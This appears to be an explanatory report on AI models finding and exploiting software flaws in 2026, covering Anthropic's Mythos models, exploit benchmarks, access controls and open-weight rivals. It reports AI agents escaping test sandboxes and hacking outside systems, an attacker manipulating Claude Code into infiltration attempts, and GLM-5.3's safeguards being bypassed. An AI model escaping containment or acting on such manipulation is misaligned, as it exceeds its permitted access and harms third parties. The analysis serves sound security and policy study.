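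There is a little evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. Garrity points to an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. When testers checked 97 serious findings from Anthropic's new open-source scanner, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings. That low share suggests that many flaws remain unfound, though the test was not designed to measure this. Further evidence came in October, when Claude found another 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects, including protections that had silently stopped working, according to Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*.

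### Closing the gap

Anthropic accepts much of the objection about patching. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) said the company would gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. In October, Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission, a long-term program to help defenders, and conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." The program starts with critical infrastructure and open-source software. For infrastructure it offers on-site engineers as well as models, which makes sense for power and water systems that can't install every update at once.

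Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, avoids the delay of human review by sending unreviewed reports straight to maintainers who ask for them, with a proposed fix where one is available. These reports carry no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates them.

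The early reports seem to be good. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, writes that 85 of the 97 findings testers checked met Anthropic's standard for disclosure and only one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports to his project were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. But the service moves the work of checking onto maintainers, and Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It is therefore least suited to overloaded projects, which account for much of the backlog.

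Proposed patches could help them more. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organizations that patch open-source software or automate patching (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Credits pay for use of the model, but someone who knows the project still has to decide whether a patch is right. Tests of AI patching have had mixed results, which suggests that this review is necessary.

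A more lasting solution is to leave attackers fewer flaws to find. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to programming languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and adding protections that defeat whole classes of exploit. Formal verification goes further than fuzzing, which can only show that the inputs tried did no harm. It proves mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program has a certain property for every possible input.

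Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, the Frontier Red Team and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Cheng did not co-write that report. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines and that the work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years.

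If a proof rules out a certain kind of memory error in a library, a stronger model won't find one there later, so errors of that kind can't add to the stock while the code stays the same. But the proof covers only the properties somebody chose to state, and the maintainers need a new proof whenever they change the code.

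## Can a model be made better for defenders without also arming attackers?

Defenders need offensive skills. A maintainer with a hundred bug reports wants to know which flaws an attacker could use, and the surest way to find out is to write the exploit. Companies hire red teams for the same reason. A model that refused all such work would be of limited use to them, but if it does the work well, it will also do it for anyone who gets access and hides their purpose. Training a model only to find and fix flaws doesn't avoid this, because attackers also need to find flaws, and knowing how to repair one provides much of what they need to exploit it. On this view, nobody can follow the advice of Cheng and his colleagues to build better models for defenders without also building better ones for attackers.

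### Leaving exploitation out of the training

In 2025, Anthropic tried to help defenders without arming attackers by leaving advanced exploitation out of Sonnet 4.5's cyber training. For some months, defensive and offensive abilities did seem to remain separate, since Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws but could rarely exploit them.

That changed in April with Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment that had yielded two working exploits with Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview produced 181. They also ran both models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Mythos Preview took control of the program's execution in ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did so in none. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

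Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train the model to exploit vulnerabilities, and that the general improvements that produced this skill also made the model better at patching. Outsiders cannot check how much security material the training included. But if their account is right, leaving exploitation out of the training can only delay the skill.

Training may still favor defenders. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's figures for Reuters. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%. Scores on CyberGym are close to the ceiling, so the near-tie there may hide a difference.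 A model that scores 54.4% on ExploitBench could also still help attackers. A developer can apparently train a model to be better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but cannot keep it from being useful for both.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the skills are dual-use but point to fuzzers as a precedent. When fuzzers came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers still became a standard part of defense. The team expects language models to do the same eventually, since defenders can fix bugs before new code ships. It concedes that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because someone with rare skills still has to turn a crash found by a fuzzer into an attack, while Mythos Preview can do that work itself.

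### How the exploit benchmarks work

In April no public benchmark was hard enough to measure this ability, so Anthropic relied mostly on examples. Two academic benchmarks appeared over the following weeks, and in May Cheng and colleagues reported Mythos Preview's results on both.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch for the flaw, and must build an exploit. Software then checks which of 16 capabilities the model achieved, with no person or model acting as judge. The highest is the ability to run any code in the V8 process, which in a browser is like taking over a tab.

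Mythos Preview reached the top on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on the standard setup, though one did so twice with its developer's own supporting software. Lee singled out an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits for the same flaw were unreliable. Reliability matters because a real attacker may get only one try. Lee and another expert had once discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex.

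ExploitGym is broader. Researchers at Berkeley and three other institutions, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, collected 898 patched flaws from open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to gain access that the target's security should prevent. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or about 17%, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks.

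Those counts include only exploits of the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview broke into another 69 targets by some other route, for a total of 226, and Opus 4.6 reached 36 in the same way. The stricter count better measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but the larger one is more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

Both benchmarks start from flaws that somebody has already found, and ExploitGym's standard runs turn off protections that real systems often have, so the scores don't measure the chance that an attack on a live system would succeed. Anthropic also tested its own models, although the ExploitBench researchers checked the results and transcripts. The scores still show rapid improvement, since a model announced two months after Opus 4.6 succeeded ten times as often on the same 898 tasks.

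Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that thieves had already exploited. The thefts happened after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model, though a few large contracts can make up most of a total like that.

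### Controlling who gets the model

If training can't teach a model defensive skills without also teaching it offensive ones, the developer has to distinguish defenders from attackers among its users. Anthropic has tried several ways to do this, each relying on a different sign that a user is a defender.

Project Glasswing selects users by identity. Anthropic chose organizations that maintain or protect critical software, and added roughly 150 in June, on the assumption that a known company with systems to protect won't use the model for crime. The drawback is that everyone else has to wait, including many small projects and hospitals. Selection also fails if somebody steals a partner's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took keys to AI services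 from their victims' software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Nobody used Mythos in those attacks.

The Cyber Verification Program instead takes applications from security teams, and those that pass Anthropic's checks get Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions. In August, Anthropic announced plans to add access to Mythos-class models. Here Anthropic treats a record of legitimate work as a sign that an applicant is a defender, but criminals can have such a record too. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

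Classifiers are automatic filters that check conversations and block harmful ones, based on the request rather than the person making it. Anthropic used them to sell Claude Fable 5 to the public while blocking dual-use cyber work. Mythos 5 is a version of the same model without those safeguards. Because a defender and an attacker may type the same words, a strict filter blocks legitimate security work, as Fable 5's did, while a loose one lets through attackers with a plausible story. In 2025, an attacker manipulated Claude Code into trying to infiltrate targets around the world.

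Since August, Anthropic has also offered Mythos 5's results without access to the model itself. Claude Security customers get the model's findings and suggested fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit. Other security companies are building the model into their products in a similar way. This approach seems the most promising of the controls because it limits what a dishonest user can get, but it doesn't rule out misuse. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code, and an accurate report of an unknown flaw in it is as useful to an attacker as to the maintainer.

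None of this helps if the model attacks somebody without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents had left testing environments and hacked into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reposted WIRED article. Early versions of Mythos had also escaped a sandbox and reached the internet during testing, according to the model's system card, cited in Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*. The people running such tests are already authorized, so vetting them more strictly wouldn't help. It might help to cut the test network off from the internet, keep real credentials out of it, and stop an agent quickly when it leaves the task. Defenders need the same precautions when they run a capable model on their own networks.

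### The dispute over withholding Mythos

Security writer Bruce Schneier considered the April announcement largely publicity and objected that cheaper models had found the same flaws. Later evidence partly supports him on finding flaws. By July, SecureWorld's *Alert* was reporting that Z.ai's free GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted detection tasks. But recognizing a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole project. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle sells that system, which includes software that directs its models' work, so the claim doesn't show what a cheap model can do alone. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at building exploits, and the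 cheaper models were far behind on that in the spring.

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher at the AI Now Institute, criticized the evidence as vague. Carlini and colleagues had admitted that some of their claims were hard to verify while most of the flaws remained unpatched. One early figure also now looks too favorable. In April, expert reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but in the much larger May sample, reviewers upheld only 62.4% of the high and critical ratings.

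The outside evidence on the model's ability to attack is better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks, including one that involves a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. The networks have no defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company. Still, Khlaaf's criticism applies better to the count of thousands of serious flaws than to the claim that the model can carry out an attack.

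Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argued for releasing such a model with refusals built in instead of withholding it. OpenAI did roughly that with GPT-5.5, which it released generally while Mythos Preview stayed restricted. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) repeated a description of the result as "Mythos-like hacking, open to all." Anthropic then moved toward Barak's position by releasing Fable 5 with classifiers. Through August it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, though it can report only the misuse it detects. Anthropic defends the delay by saying it used the time to build the safeguards that made a wider release possible. That is a reason to withhold a model briefly, and it gets weaker as the safeguards improve.

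Open-source developers and others objected to letting one company decide who may use the best defensive tools. *Project Glasswing* gives Anthropic that power, and a company left off the list has no obvious way to appeal. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents openness as the safer course and accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hold back cheaper competitors. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, offer defenders a protection that Anthropic doesn't, because no provider can read their data or cut off their access. Attackers get the same protection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and that no one can recall the copies. A company that controls access to its model can still withdraw it from users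 it should not have approved.

### What attackers have done so far

Most of the public evidence on misuse comes from Anthropic's own reports on the people it banned. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, found that about two-thirds of the attackers used AI for preparation and only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. But the share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second.

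The rise may partly reflect better detection of serious attackers, and Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to analyze. These factors less easily explain another of its findings, that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Knowing many techniques is therefore no longer much evidence of a person's ability. The more dangerous attackers stood out by building systems that let the model carry out several stages of an attack with little supervision.

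The September report gives examples. A group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one part of that operation, AI agents did nearly all the collecting of login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. CyberScoop also highlighted a group of Chinese undergraduates running what it called an exploit foundry.

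Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show how common such attacks are. The models gave attackers more speed and reach across the whole attack, which Anthropic considers a more pronounced risk than exploit writing alone. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which anyone can buy, so withholding Mythos could not have prevented attacks of this kind, though better safeguards on the models they used might have.

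### How long the head start lasted

Cheng and colleagues forecast that defenders would have until at least November 2026. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published its weights after about two weeks of safety testing with selected partners. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". If so, Glasswing's head start over open-weight models lasted less than five months and ended almost three months before the earliest forecast date.

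Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that nobody could confine these capabilities to well-meaning users any longer. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wanted to move the discussion away from denying attackers access to the best models. Both were premature, because CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, which could hardly write an exploit. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better in July, scoring 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation.

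Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview depends on the test. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, found them nearly equal, with 50 working exploits in 410 attempts against 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours. If its test was ExploitGym, which has the same time limit, Mythos Preview had completed 157. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's index combines many tests, so GLM-5.3 could trail overall and still be nearly level at building exploits.

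The lead is short even on the longer estimate. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. A long simulated attack also cost less with an open-weight model, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

Safeguards did little to make up for the shorter lead. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple methods that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in that comparison, though CAISI had independently judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3's release also helped defenders whom Anthropic had left out. Z.ai launched a code-scanning service at the same time, and anyone with the hardware can run the model privately.

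In an October reply that Blanco summarizes, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, no one had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. An attacker who runs the model on his own machines also leaves a provider no account to ban and no logs to study. Investigators may see a rise in attacks on newly patched flaws well before they can tell which model wrote the exploits.
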